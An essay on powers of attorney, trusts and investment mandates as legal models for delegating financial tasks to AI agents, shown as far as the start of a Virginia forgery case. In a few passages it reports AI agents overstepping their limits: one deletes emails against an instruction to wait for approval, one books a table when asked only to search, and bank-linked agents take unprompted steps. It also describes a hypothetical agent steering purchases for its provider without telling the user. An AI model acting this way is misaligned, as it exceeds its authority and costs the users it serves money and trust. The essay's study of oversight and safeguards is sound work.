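# Powers of attorney, trusts and discretionary investment mandates as precedents for broad delegation to AI agents

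## What broad delegation is and how law handles it

In broad delegation, one person gives another standing power over a whole part of their life, usually their money, and lets that other person make the individual decisions. Suppose a retired teacher, Ruth, wants someone to pay her bills, invest her savings and file her tax and insurance forms. Ruth is the principal, the person who grants the authority and whose affairs are at stake. In law, anyone she authorises to act for her is her agent. Until recently, that meant a person or a firm, such as a nephew or a bank. Companies now also offer AI agents, AI systems that do things such as make payments or bookings on a user's behalf, and some people have started to give them parts of this work.

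### Incomplete instructions and agency costs

Ruth could write instructions for any one event she foresees, but she can't foresee them all. Paying the electricity bill each month is easy to specify, but if a faulty meter tripled the bill, a sensible helper would query it before paying. Her insurer might raise the premium by a third at renewal, or the boiler might fail in the week when most of her cash sits in a fixed-term deposit. Even if she could foresee every such event, writing instructions for them all would take more work than paying the bills.

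In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare how computer scientists and lawyers treat instructions that can't cover every case. Computer scientists call this problem incomplete objective specification, because whoever writes down an AI system's goal can't also list every behaviour the goal should exclude. Courts handle the same problem between people through implied authority, the power to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. In one of the paper's examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS costs $95 and the Postal Service $75. The principal didn't name a carrier, so an agent who picks UPS because the mail has been unreliable is probably within their authority. An agent who spends $150 probably isn't, and would then owe the extra $50.

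Implied authority fills the gaps by giving the agent discretion, which is risky because Ruth sees less than her agent does and their interests differ. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who sets out to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The principal gets the widgets at the expected price and has no reason to suspect anything. The agent would be unlikely to try this if the principal could see the seller's invoice. Not seeing it would matter much less if the agent had nothing to gain, though even an honest agent can make mistakes.

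Economists call the costs of this problem agency costs. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the term its standard definition in 1976. It covers what a principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains after both. More watching usually reduces the loss, but at some point it costs more than it saves. If Ruth checks every invoice herself, she will catch most cheating but gain very little from delegating.

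With an AI agent, the interest that competes with the user's is mostly that of the provider, the company that builds or operates the agent. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (2026), in *Agentic AI and consumers*, lists the risk that an AI agent is not a "faithful servant". Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, give a hypothetical example of the same problem with hotel bookings. They also cite a real product, Amazon's shopping agent, whose users aren't told how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. This isn't evidence that Amazon steers customers, but it means they would have trouble finding out if it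 did.

Plain errors can also go unnoticed. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered, so the true delay may well be longer.

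### Three legal forms

Someone in Ruth's position has three main legal forms to choose from, and many people end up using more than one.

A **power of attorney** is a document in which one person, say Ruth, authorises another, say her nephew Daniel, to act in her name. Ruth still owns all her property. When Daniel signs a contract within his authority, it binds Ruth and not him. In England and Wales, lawyers call Ruth the donor and Daniel the attorney, though he need not be a lawyer. Under the old common-law rule, Daniel's authority ended when Ruth lost mental capacity, which is when she would need him most. Legislatures therefore created the durable power of attorney, which continues after she loses capacity.

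With a **trust**, Ruth, as settlor, transfers legal ownership of her savings to a trustee, who must manage them for the beneficiaries. Ruth chooses the beneficiaries and can be one herself. The trustee deals with banks and brokers as owner and ordinarily doesn't take orders from anyone. The standard American definition of agency, which Riedl and Desai quote, covers only a person who acts "subject to the principal's control", so a trustee usually isn't an agent in the strict sense. A trust covers only the property placed in it, so Ruth's trustee can invest her savings but can't sign her personal tax return.

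A **discretionary mandate** is a contract that lets an investment firm trade Ruth's portfolio without asking her before each trade. The firm needs a licence and answers to a financial regulator. Ruth still owns the investments, and a separate institution, the custodian, usually holds them, so the firm can buy and sell but can't easily take the money. If there is an investment policy statement, it sets the portfolio's objective, the benchmark for judging its performance, the limits on what the firm may buy and the reports Ruth will get.

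| | Power of attorney | Trust | Discretionary mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the property | The principal | The trustee, for the beneficiaries | The client |
| What the authority covers | Whatever the document grants, from one account to nearly all of a person's affairs | The property in the trust | One portfolio |
| Who can end it | The principal, while they have mental capacity; after that, a court | The settlor, if the trust is revocable; otherwise a court or, in some places, all the beneficiaries together | The client, by notice under the contract |
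| Who watches when the principal cannot | Relatives and others who can go to court; in England and Wales, also a public guardian | The beneficiaries, who can ask for accounts and sue; a trust protector, if there is one | Whoever now acts for the client, such as a guardian; the regulator, at the level of the firm |

A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who holds a power over the trust, for instance to replace the trustee.

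Revocation is a strong safeguard only while Ruth can use it. If she develops dementia, she can neither cancel Daniel's authority nor understand her bank statements, and under a power of attorney there may be no one else whose job is to check them. A cousin can go to court, but only after noticing that something may be wrong. Trusts are probably better monitored, since the beneficiaries have their own money at stake. The regulator that oversees firms with investment mandates employs professional inspectors, but they examine the firms and will rarely look at Ruth's portfolio.

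Revoking an AI agent's authority also has to cut off its access in practice. Vogel recounts that one tester of an AI assistant called Instinct disconnected her account but still received a summary of her inbox hours later.

### Fiduciaries, loyalty and care

Daniel and the trustee are fiduciaries, and in most cases so is the portfolio manager. Each holds power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Most court cases about fiduciaries concern one of two duties.

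The duty of loyalty is the duty to act for the principal or beneficiary rather than for oneself. The widget buyer broke it by pocketing $1,000, even though the principal paid no more than they had agreed to. A breach doesn't require a loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares on information from a client without harming the client.

The duty of care requires a person to act with the skill and diligence that people expect in the role. Daniel would break it if he forgot to renew Ruth's home insurance, even though he would gain nothing. Courts generally expect more of a professional than of a nephew. They also look at how the person reached the decision, so a carefully researched investment that later falls in value is not a breach.

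A fiduciary who breaks either duty may face a surcharge, a court order to repay the losses from their own money. A disloyal fiduciary may also have to hand over the profit.

Lawyers also rely on these duties to cover what Ruth's list leaves out. Riedl and Desai cite a comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, that a general duty of loyalty in theory "makes it unnecessary" to spell out everything an agent may and may not do. Daniel may not buy Ruth's car from her at half its value, even though she never thought to forbid it.

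### Rules in advance and standards afterwards

"No gifts above $500" is a rule. Ruth or a legislature sets the limit before anyone acts, and a bank clerk can apply it without knowing anything else about the family. "Invest as a prudent person would" is a standard. A judge determines exactly what it requires in a particular case only afterward, by looking at what the trustee knew and did.

Rules take effort to write but little to apply, and they give bad results in cases nobody foresaw. The $500 limit stops Daniel from looting Ruth's account through gifts to himself, but it also stops him from giving her youngest granddaughter the $2,000 that Ruth gave each of the others when they married. A standard would allow the wedding present. But it protects Ruth only if there are records, somebody notices the problem and sues, and the person at fault has money to pay. Much of a standard's value probably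 comes before any lawsuit, from agents who behave well because a judge might one day review their records.

Standards lose that early effect when software acts instead of a person. An AI agent is not an agent in law and, as Riedl and Desai point out, can't suffer the financial and criminal penalties that discipline a human one. Rules, though, may constrain an AI agent better than a human one. Daniel can overspend and leave Ruth to sue him, but a payment system can decline an AI agent's transaction above the cap. This works only if the limit is enforced outside the AI agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told her AI agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails anyway. Her rule seems to have existed only in the agent's instructions.

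### What AI agents do for people in late 2026

Scripps News' *Would you trust AI to control your money?* (2026) reports that AI can now pay people's bills, move their money and make financial decisions for them. Large companies' products are mostly more cautious. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), AI agents can pay without access to the user's actual card details, and every purchase requires a security check. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but the wallet is open at first only to Pro subscribers in the US, who can review the items, the total and the card before they approve a purchase. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories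 or time periods.

That later version would be full delegation, in which the AI agent uses its own discretion within set rules. A spending limit does not determine whether the agent spends well. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

Google has been even more careful. It now lets people connect its Gemini assistant to their bank accounts to analyze their spending, but not to make purchases (Bonk, 2026, *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts*).

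Some customers give AI agents their bank logins, which most banks' guidelines forbid, and the agent then works inside the account as if it were the customer. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, reports that some AI agents had contacted call centres or taken steps that appeared independent of any instruction. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue AI agents on its platforms. Many banks can't tell whether the user directed a given action. Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party AI agents, and most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by late November major US banks were telling customers they would be on their own if an AI agent made a mistake or was hacked.

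Some AI agents pause for the user's approval before each action, while others run whole workflows unsupervised. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority described early shopping agents as able to search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. Instinct went further in a case that Vogel retells. The investor Jason Yeh asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

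The best figures on how approval changes with experience come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step.

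I would expect that to work less well for Ruth.

A programmer can often see within minutes whether code runs, but someone who chooses the wrong insurance may not find out until they make a claim. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that long delegation may weaken people's ability to spot errors. There is little direct evidence either way, because software engineering made up nearly half of the AI agent activity Anthropic measured across its customers, and finance at most a few per cent.

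If people stop approving an AI agent's actions in personal finance, as they have in coding, Ruth will depend on the agent much as she would have depended on Daniel. Which of the law's safeguards would still protect her, and which work only because the agent is someone a court can punish? The precedents start with the statutes on powers of attorney in the United States and in England and Wales. The trust cases include *Marsman v. Nasca*, on how courts review a trustee's discretion, and *Armitage v Nurse*, on the duties that no document can remove. The section on investment mandates covers Unilever's dispute with its manager Mercury and the software-related failures at Schwab, Western Asset and AXA Rosenberg. The AI AGENT Act, a draft US bill on AI agents, comes last.

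## The Uniform Power of Attorney Act: what an agent may do and owes

Each US state makes its own law on powers of attorney, but most have now adopted some version of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, also called the Uniform Law Commission, wrote the act as a model for the states. The commission's drafts have no force until a state legislature adopts them (Nebraska Commission on Uniform State Laws, *2025 Annual Report to the Nebraska State Legislature*, 2025). Whitton, in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (2013), counted 14 jurisdictions that had adopted the act. By October 2023, 30 states other than Michigan had done so (Michigan Legislature, *House Bills 4644 through 4646 (as passed by the House)*, 2023), and Michigan followed that November. So at least 31 states have the act in 2026. The District of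 Columbia has also adopted it, according to the National Notary Association. California still uses an older uniform act.

The act covers money and property and leaves health care to other laws. Most of its provisions are defaults, which apply unless the document provides otherwise. For example, a power of attorney is durable by default. Under the previous uniform act, from 1979, it was durable only if the document included a sentence to that effect.

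An agent under the act must be a "person", which includes companies as well as individuals. Ruth could appoint Daniel, a bank or the provider of an AI agent, if the provider accepted, but not the software itself. If Daniel used an AI agent to pay her bills, he would presumably still answer to her for every payment.

### General authority and express-grant acts

Sections 204 to 216 describe an agent's authority over thirteen subjects, such as real property, banks, insurance, retirement plans and taxes. A principal can grant the authority described in any of these sections by naming its subject. If Ruth's document mentions "taxes", for example, Daniel can do everything in section 216, including signing her returns, paying what she owes, collecting refunds and dealing with the tax authorities. The act's optional form has a space for the principal's initials beside each subject and one for all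 of them. A sentence that lets the agent do everything the principal could do also grants authority over all thirteen subjects.

With a few initials, Ruth could therefore give Daniel general authority over real property and banks, which would let him sell or mortgage her house and move her savings to a bank of his choosing. Section 203 adds powers that come with every subject, including the power to read her mail and hire a discretionary investment manager.

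Even the widest general grant leaves out eight acts. Under section 201(a), the agent may do these only if the document expressly grants the authority:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime
- make gifts
- create or change survivorship rights, such as joint ownership in which the surviving owner takes everything
- create or change a beneficiary designation, for example on a life insurance policy
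- delegate the agent's authority to someone else
- waive the principal's right to payments under a joint and survivor annuity
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for others and is free to delegate
- refuse property, such as an inheritance (states can leave this one off the list)

These are express-grant acts, which American lawyers call "hot powers". The Act singles them out because they can deplete the principal's property or change the estate plan. If Daniel sells Ruth's house at a fair price, she has the money instead of the house, but if he gives the house away, she gets nothing for it. A change of beneficiary is harder to notice because it takes no money from Ruth while she is alive and never appears on a bank statement. The money goes to the wrong person after her death, when she can't object.

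The drafters could have banned these acts altogether, but some families need them. Whitton, a law professor who served as the drafting committee's reporter, gives the example of a client called Douglas. He and his wife have helped one child with a down payment on a house, another with law school and the third with legal bills, and they sometimes change which child will inherit what to even this out. He wants his wife to be able to continue doing this if he loses capacity, so his power of attorney has to let her make gifts and change beneficiaries.

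The act leaves this decision to the principal. Its form lists the express-grant acts separately, under a warning that they could greatly reduce the principal's property or change who inherits it, and the principal must initial each one to grant it. In a national survey before drafting began, more than 70% of respondents agreed that a document should have to state any power to make gifts. The survey drew 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, mostly through lawyers' organisations. The warning protects only people who read it, though, and someone in a hurry can initial all eight lines without doing so.

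A list like this would be fairly easy to apply to an AI agent. An insurer's website could refuse any change of beneficiary by an AI agent unless the policyholder had separately allowed it. Gifts would be harder to block, because a payment system would process a $5,000 transfer to Daniel the same way whether it was a gift or repayment for a new boiler.

### Gifts and the agent's own interests

When a power of attorney allows the agent to make gifts, Section 217 caps gifts to any one person at the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, which is the amount a taxpayer can give each recipient in a year without the gift counting for that tax. The cap doubles if the principal's spouse agrees to split the gift for tax purposes. The principal can raise or lower the cap in the document.

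Because the cap applies to each recipient, it does little to protect a principal with many relatives. If the exclusion is $19,000, an agent could give ten relatives a total of $190,000 in a year without exceeding the cap. The same section limits the total by allowing only gifts that fit the principal's known objectives or, if the agent doesn't know them, the principal's best interest. Relevant factors include how much the principal owns, what they will need to live on and what they have given in the past.

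Daniel faces another restriction because he is Ruth's nephew. Under section 201(b), unless the power of attorney says otherwise, an agent who isn't the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant can't use it to give an interest in the principal's property to themselves or to anyone they have a legal duty to support. Even if Ruth initialled the gift line, Daniel can't give himself a birthday present from her money or put his ten-year-old son's name on her account. He could make a gift to his adult sister. The same restriction would apply to Ruth's brothers and sisters, or to a partner she never married, if one of them were her agent.

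General authority over "personal and family maintenance" lets an agent keep up the customary standard of living of the principal, their spouse, their children and anyone else they have usually supported. These payments need no power to make gifts, and the gift cap doesn't apply to them. An agent can therefore keep paying a grandson's university fees if the principal has usually supported him. However, an agent who is the principal's child also has some room to describe payments to themselves as support, and the main protection against this is the agent's duties.

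### The duties in section 114

Section 114 imposes three duties that a power of attorney cannot remove. The agent must act as they actually know the principal reasonably expects or, where they don't know, in the principal's best interest. They must act in good faith, which the act defines as honesty in fact, and stay within the authority the document grants.

The act puts the principal's expectations first because its drafters preferred substituted judgment, which means deciding as the principal would have decided. English law uses a best-interests standard instead. Suppose Ruth has always kept her savings at a local credit union because she trusts the people there. If Daniel, her agent, knows that she expects the money to stay there, and the expectation is reasonable, he should leave it, even if he is right that she could earn more elsewhere.

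The act doesn't require principals to write down their expectations, and they often don't. Whitton warns that a document full of specific wishes can leave the agent unable to respond when circumstances change. Douglas's wife hardly needs a document, since the two of them have made these decisions together for years. But Douglas names his 26-year-old son to take over if she can't serve. The son has never seen his parents' finances, doesn't get on with his younger brother and doesn't yet know about the appointment. He would owe the same duty as his mother but have almost none of her knowledge, so in practice he would often have to fall back on Douglas's best interest.

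An AI agent would probably start out much like the son. It might work out Ruth's habits from ten years of bank statements, but people's habits don't always reflect what they want, and the statements wouldn't show why she stayed with the credit union.

The other duties are defaults, which the principal can change or leave out. The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and avoid conflicts of interest that would impair the agent's judgment. They must show the care, competence and diligence of an ordinary agent in similar circumstances. They must also keep records, cooperate with whoever makes the principal's health-care decisions and try to preserve the principal's estate plan, as far as they know it and it still serves the principal's interest.

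The drafters made loyalty and care optional, though not honesty, so that principals could choose an agent with divided interests or a well-meaning relative who isn't good with money. Section 115 separately limits how far a document can excuse an agent from liability, and no document can excuse dishonesty. An agent whom the principal chose for special skills, or who claimed to have them, faces a stricter test because a court must take those skills into account. If a provider advertised expert financial management and then accepted appointment as Ruth's agent, the advertising could count against it.

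### Loyalty between relatives

Traditional agency law required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Section 114(d) relaxes this rule, so an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence in the principal's best interest isn't liable merely because they also benefit or have a conflicting interest.

The drafters chose this approach because most agents under powers of attorney are relatives, who usually have conflicts of interest they can't avoid. A daughter who expects to inherit her mother's house benefits when she spends her mother's money on a new roof. If she co-owns the house, she benefits immediately. A strict rule against such conflicts would put her in breach for doing what her mother needs, or at least make her reluctant to have the roof replaced.

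The softer rule doesn't excuse an agent who puts their own interest first. The official comments give the example of a principal who wants to help one side of the family by investing in a business owned by a relative, who is also the agent. If the power of attorney doesn't mention this wish, the investment may look like a breach of loyalty, so the comments recommend that the principal write it down, change the default duty, or both. Whitton thinks lawyers often overlook this step, which leaves an honest agent with a conflict between what the principal expects and what the default duties require.

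The same reasoning probably doesn't apply to a provider whose AI agent earns commission from a hotel chain, because the provider can turn down the commission, whereas a daughter can't stop being an heir.

### Who can see the records and who can go to court

The agent must keep a record of all receipts, payments and transactions unless the document removes that duty. The act doesn't require regular accounts. Under section 114(h), the agent has to disclose the records only when a court orders it or someone on a short list asks. The agent then has 30 days to comply or to explain in writing why more time is needed, which extends the deadline by another 30 days. Section 116 has a much longer list of people who can ask a court to review the agent's actions.

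| | Can demand the records | Can ask a court for review |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | Yes | Yes |
| A guardian, conservator or other fiduciary acting for the principal | Yes | Yes |
| A government agency that protects vulnerable people | Yes | Yes |
| The person who makes the principal's health-care decisions | No | Yes |
| Spouse, parent, descendant or presumptive heir | No | Yes |
| Someone due to receive property or benefits when the principal dies | No | Yes |
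| A caregiver, or another person with sufficient interest in the principal's welfare | No | Yes |
| A bank or other party asked to accept the power of attorney | No | Yes |

After the principal's death, the personal representative, who settles the estate, or a successor to the estate can also demand the records.

The first list is short to protect the principal's privacy. While Ruth has capacity, she should decide who reads her bank statements, and she may not want her cousin to see them. She can also have a petition under section 116 dismissed, unless the court finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke Daniel's authority. This lets her defend an agent she trusts against relatives who don't like him.

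The arrangement works less well once the principal loses capacity and can't ask for the records herself. A guardian could ask, but many people sign a power of attorney to avoid having a guardian, so there probably isn't one. That leaves a government agency to ask, and it may not know she exists. The official comments acknowledge that court review may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal. But a relative who goes to court has to pay for the case and persuade a judge that something is wrong without first seeing the records that would show it.

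Virginia gives relatives more help. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (2026), most of the people who can go to court can first ask the agent directly, if they believe in good faith that the principal is incapacitated. The agent must then disclose their actions over the past five years and allow a reasonable inspection of the records. Principals can opt out, but under the 2026 amendment, an opt-out in a document created from 1 July 2026 is valid only if the principal has signed or initialled a statement that they understand it and want it, even if it might harm their interests after they lose capacity.

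Virginia's approach looks better for most people, because the principal can still choose privacy but has to ask for it. Some agents will have to answer requests from relatives who are merely nosy or hostile, but that usually costs less than a lawsuit.

An AI agent could easily keep records, since software can log every payment it makes. Ruth would still need someone who has both the right to read those records and a reason to do so.

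### How authority ends or passes to someone else

Under section 110, a power of attorney ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is complete or when its terms provide for it to end. It also ends if the agent dies, loses capacity or resigns and the document names no replacement. If the agent is the principal's spouse, the agent's authority ends when either spouse files for divorce, annulment or legal separation, unless the document provides otherwise. Age alone doesn't invalidate a power of attorney, so one signed in 2008 can still be valid in 2026.

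Revoking a power of attorney can go wrong in two ways. If Ruth signs a new power of attorney in favour of her friend Anne, Daniel's remains in force unless the new document expressly revokes it. This rule is meant to let someone appoint a second agent for a single house sale without accidentally dismissing the first, but it means that Ruth could have two agents when she thinks she has one. Revocation also doesn't affect people who don't know about it. If Ruth revokes Daniel's authority on Monday and her bank honours his instruction in good faith on Tuesday, the transaction binds her, so she has to tell the bank as well as Daniel.

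An AI agent with its own credentials could be easier to stop, because the bank could cancel them at once. If it logs in with Ruth's password, the bank has nothing separate to cancel.

Once Ruth lacks capacity, only a court can remove Daniel against his will. If a conservator is appointed to manage her property, Daniel keeps his authority unless the court limits or ends it, but he must then account to the conservator too. Someone can also abuse revocation by persuading a confused person to dismiss an honest agent. A Hawaii bill, described in Civil Beat's *S.B. No. 595* (2025), proposed a waiting period and a filing with the state's adult protection service before a principal with a diagnosed cognitive deficit could change agents.

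Section 111 lets each coagent act alone unless the document requires coagents to act together, so naming two agents doesn't mean that both must approve each payment. The official comments advise against coagents in most cases and generally favor one agent with a named successor. With coagents, a principal who has capacity must watch two people instead of one, and after the principal loses capacity, the two may fight for control. Requiring joint decisions would solve part of this but slow decisions down.

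A successor agent gets the same powers as the original agent unless the document limits them. That is a risk for Douglas, who trusts his wife to change beneficiaries but doesn't want his son to have that power. Agents don't have to monitor each other. But an agent who actually knows that another agent is breaching their duty, or is about to, must tell the principal and, if the principal is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect the principal. An agent who fails to do this is liable for the foreseeable losses they could have prevented.

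### A worked example

Helen is an 84-year-old widow with $240,000 in savings, a house worth $400,000 and a pension of $30,000 a year. Her life insurance will pay $100,000, half to her daughter Carol and half to her son Mark. For years she has given each of them $10,000 every December. She signs the act's form, names Carol as her agent, and initials all the general subjects and the line for gifts. She leaves the beneficiary line blank and gives no special instructions.

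Helen then develops dementia and moves to a care home that costs $108,000 a year. Over the next year Carol pays the fees, gives Mark his usual $10,000, gives herself $50,000 for a new kitchen and makes herself the only beneficiary of the insurance. This example assumes a gift cap of $19,000.

| What Carol does | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $108,000 in care fees | Yes | The general grant covers banking and Helen's maintenance |
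| Gives Mark $10,000 | Probably | Helen allowed gifts, and this one is below the cap and follows her habit |
| Gives herself $50,000 | At most $19,000, and probably only $10,000 | The rest exceeds the cap or Helen's known wishes |
| Makes herself sole beneficiary | No | Helen didn't grant this power |

The cap alone rules out $31,000 of Carol's gift to herself. The next $9,000 is below the cap, but Helen never gave that much and now needs the money for care, so a court would probably reject it too. The first $10,000 follows Helen's habit, and Carol may receive it because she is Helen's daughter, whereas a nephew acting as Helen's agent couldn't have given himself any of it.

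By the end of the year, Helen's savings have fallen to $102,000. Her care costs $78,000 a year more than her pension covers, so Carol's excess $40,000 would have paid for about six more months of care. Carol may now have to sell the house sooner. She has the power to do so, and the sale itself is proper if she gets a fair price and Helen needs the money, even if Helen's will leaves the house to Mark.

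Under section 117, Carol must restore Helen's property to the value it would have had without the violation. If the savings would have earned 4% a year and the case takes two years, she owes $43,264. If she paid her own lawyer $15,000 from Helen's account, she must return that too, for a total of $58,264. Other laws may add penalties.

This formula provides no remedy for the change of insurance beneficiary, because the change hasn't reduced the value of Helen's property, although it will cost Mark $50,000 when she dies. He needs a court to undo the change, preferably before the insurer pays Carol.

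Mark first has to learn about it. Helen can no longer ask for the records, and she has no guardian. Adult protective services could demand them, but the care home has no reason to call the agency, since Carol pays its bills on time. If Mark asks, Carol can refuse, because a son isn't on the short list of people entitled to the records. He could ask a court for review, but he has received his usual $10,000 and may suspect nothing. In Virginia he could probably demand to see what Carol had done, unless Helen had opted out.

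After Helen's death, her personal representative could also demand the records. But Helen may well have chosen Carol for that job. If so, Mark would have to rely on his own right as an heir.

The insurer was in a better position than Mark to stop the change of beneficiary. It could have asked for Helen's form and seen the blank line, though the act doesn't require it to investigate.

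## When banks and others must honour a power of attorney

The uniform act doesn't require Helen's insurer to investigate because its drafters also worried that businesses would refuse valid powers of attorney. An agent's authority is useless if nobody will act on it. If Ruth has lost capacity and her bank turns Daniel away, she can't go to the branch and fix the problem herself. But a bank that obeys anyone holding a signed form will eventually give someone's savings to a thief.

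Banks can repeatedly refuse to act on a valid power of attorney. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme (2025), in *Bank had no basis for refusing to act on enduring power of attorney*, describes a man called Brett, who had held a valid power over Chloe's property since 2009. Two years before Chloe was diagnosed with dementia, he took a copy to her bank and asked to become a signatory on her accounts. The bank refused then and each time he came back.

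In 2002, before the act, an editorial board for American uniform trust and estate laws sent a national survey to the probate and elder-law sections of all the state bar associations, fellows of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, and similar groups. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reports that 63% of respondents occasionally had difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and 17% frequently did. Lawyers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. The percentages also count lawyers, not documents, so they don't measure how often banks refused. Still, the problem can't have been rare if four in five of these specialists had run into it. More than 70% wanted the law both to protect people who rely on a power of attorney and to penalise people who refuse one. Sections 119 and 120 of the act do roughly that.

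### What a bank can rely on

Suppose Ruth's boiler has failed, and Daniel asks her bank to release savings for a new one. Section 119 protects the bank only if Ruth's power of attorney is "acknowledged", which the act defines as "purportedly verified before a notary public" or a similar official. The word "purportedly" means the bank can rely on a notary's stamp that looks right, even if it later turns out to be fake.

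The bank must also act in good faith and without actual knowledge that the document is invalid or has ended, or that Daniel is exceeding or misusing his authority. A bank that knows of no such problem may treat the document as genuine and Daniel as acting properly. Good faith in the act means honesty, so a bank doesn't seem to lose its protection through carelessness alone.

In a large organisation, only the knowledge of the employee who handles the transaction counts. As the act is worded, if Ruth told one branch that she had dismissed Daniel, a clerk at another branch who hadn't heard could still safely pay him. The act has no separate rule for a payment that no employee handles, such as an automated transfer.

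If the bank has doubts, it can ask Daniel for three things and rely on them without investigating further:

- a certification of any relevant fact, which he signs under penalty of perjury
- an English translation, if part of the document is in another language
- a lawyer's opinion on a question of law, if the bank gives its reason for asking in writing

Ruth pays for the translation or the opinion unless the bank asks for it more than seven business days after Daniel presents the document.

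The certification is the cheapest of these and probably the weakest. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois HB 4462 Proposed Changes to Power of Attorney Acceptance Requirements* (2026) describes the Illinois version, in which the agent confirms, among other things, that the principal is alive and hasn't revoked the power. An honest agent will take care over this, but a dishonest one can lie again. The only extra protection comes from the threat of prosecution, which doesn't deter software. If an AI agent presented Ruth's document, a person would have to sign the certification and take legal responsibility for it.

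### When a bank can refuse

Section 120 gives the bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of the three items. If Daniel presents it on Monday the 1st, the bank has until Wednesday the 10th. If it asks on the last day and Daniel delivers his certification that afternoon, the bank has another five business days, until Wednesday the 17th. It can therefore keep Ruth waiting 16 days for her boiler money without breaking the rule. But it can't require a new power of attorney on its own form, which Ruth couldn't sign if she no longer had capacity.

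A bank may refuse an acknowledged power of attorney if:

- it wouldn't have to carry out the transaction for the principal in the same circumstances
- the transaction would conflict with federal law
- it actually knows that the agent's authority or the document has ended
- the agent won't supply a certification, translation or opinion that it has asked for
- it believes in good faith that the document is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction
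- it reports suspected abuse of the principal by the agent, or by someone working with the agent, to adult protective services, or knows that someone else has done so

The good-faith ground is the widest, because the bank can use it even after the agent has supplied everything the bank requested. The bank's belief must be real and must concern the particular document or agent's authority, so a general policy of distrusting powers of attorney isn't enough.

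If a bank refuses without one of these grounds, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal fees of the person who sued. If Ruth's pipes freeze while the bank delays, she cannot recover the cost of the damage under section 120, though she might under other state law. Bloomberg Law's *New York's New Power of Attorney Law* lists several states that go further, including New York and Florida, where courts can also award damages. Indiana allows three times the actual damages. The act also offers states a narrower version of section 120, which penalises refusal only when the document follows the official form or is a military power of attorney.

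### Who bears the loss

Sections 119 and 120 require banks and others to accept a power of attorney, and in return excuse them from investigating the agent or what the agent does. If the document is invalid, the principal bears the loss. The drafters chose this arrangement because people who expect to lose money on invalid documents will refuse valid ones too, and families then have to ask a court for a guardian. To prevent abuse, the drafters relied instead on the list of acts that require an express grant of authority, the agent's duties and the right of relatives to go to court.

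The common law had already put part of this risk on principals through apparent authority, which is the authority an outsider reasonably believes an agent has because of how the principal has behaved. Say Daniel has paid Ruth's bills through her bank for ten years with her approval, and she then dismisses him in a private letter. His actual authority ends when he reads it, but the bank sees no change. If he withdraws $5,000 the next day, Ruth bears the loss and has to recover it from him.

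This is harsh on Ruth but fairly sensible, because she created the appearance of authority and could have corrected it with a phone call. Section 110 of the uniform act follows the same idea and protects a bank that hasn't heard of a revocation or of the principal's death.

| What the bank didn't know when it paid | Who bears the loss under the uniform act |
|---|---|
| Ruth had revoked Daniel's authority | Ruth, with a claim against Daniel if he knew |
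| Ruth had died | Her estate, with a claim against Daniel if he knew |
| Daniel was taking the money for himself | Ruth, with a claim against Daniel |
| Someone had forged Ruth's signature and the notary's stamp | Ruth, with a claim against the forger |

The table applies when the document was acknowledged and the bank acted in good faith. In each case, the claimant can recover only what Daniel or the forger can pay.

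Telling the bank that a power of attorney has been revoked doesn't always stop the former attorney from moving money. In another New Zealand case, from the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank communication over power of attorney request inadequate* (2025), a customer called Jamie revoked two people's power of attorney over his accounts in March 2023, and the bank confirmed the change. The next month, one of them had the bank send $20,000 abroad from Jamie's joint account with Madge. Madge had separately given the same two people power over her accounts, which may explain why the bank made the payment.

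### A forged page in Virginia

The bargain is easiest to defend when the principal chose the agent who acted wrongly, and hardest when the principal never signed the document. The Virginia Court of Appeals faced the latter situation in *Robert K. Harwood, L.C. v. Juan Carlos Aranibar Chinchilla* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Ortiz.

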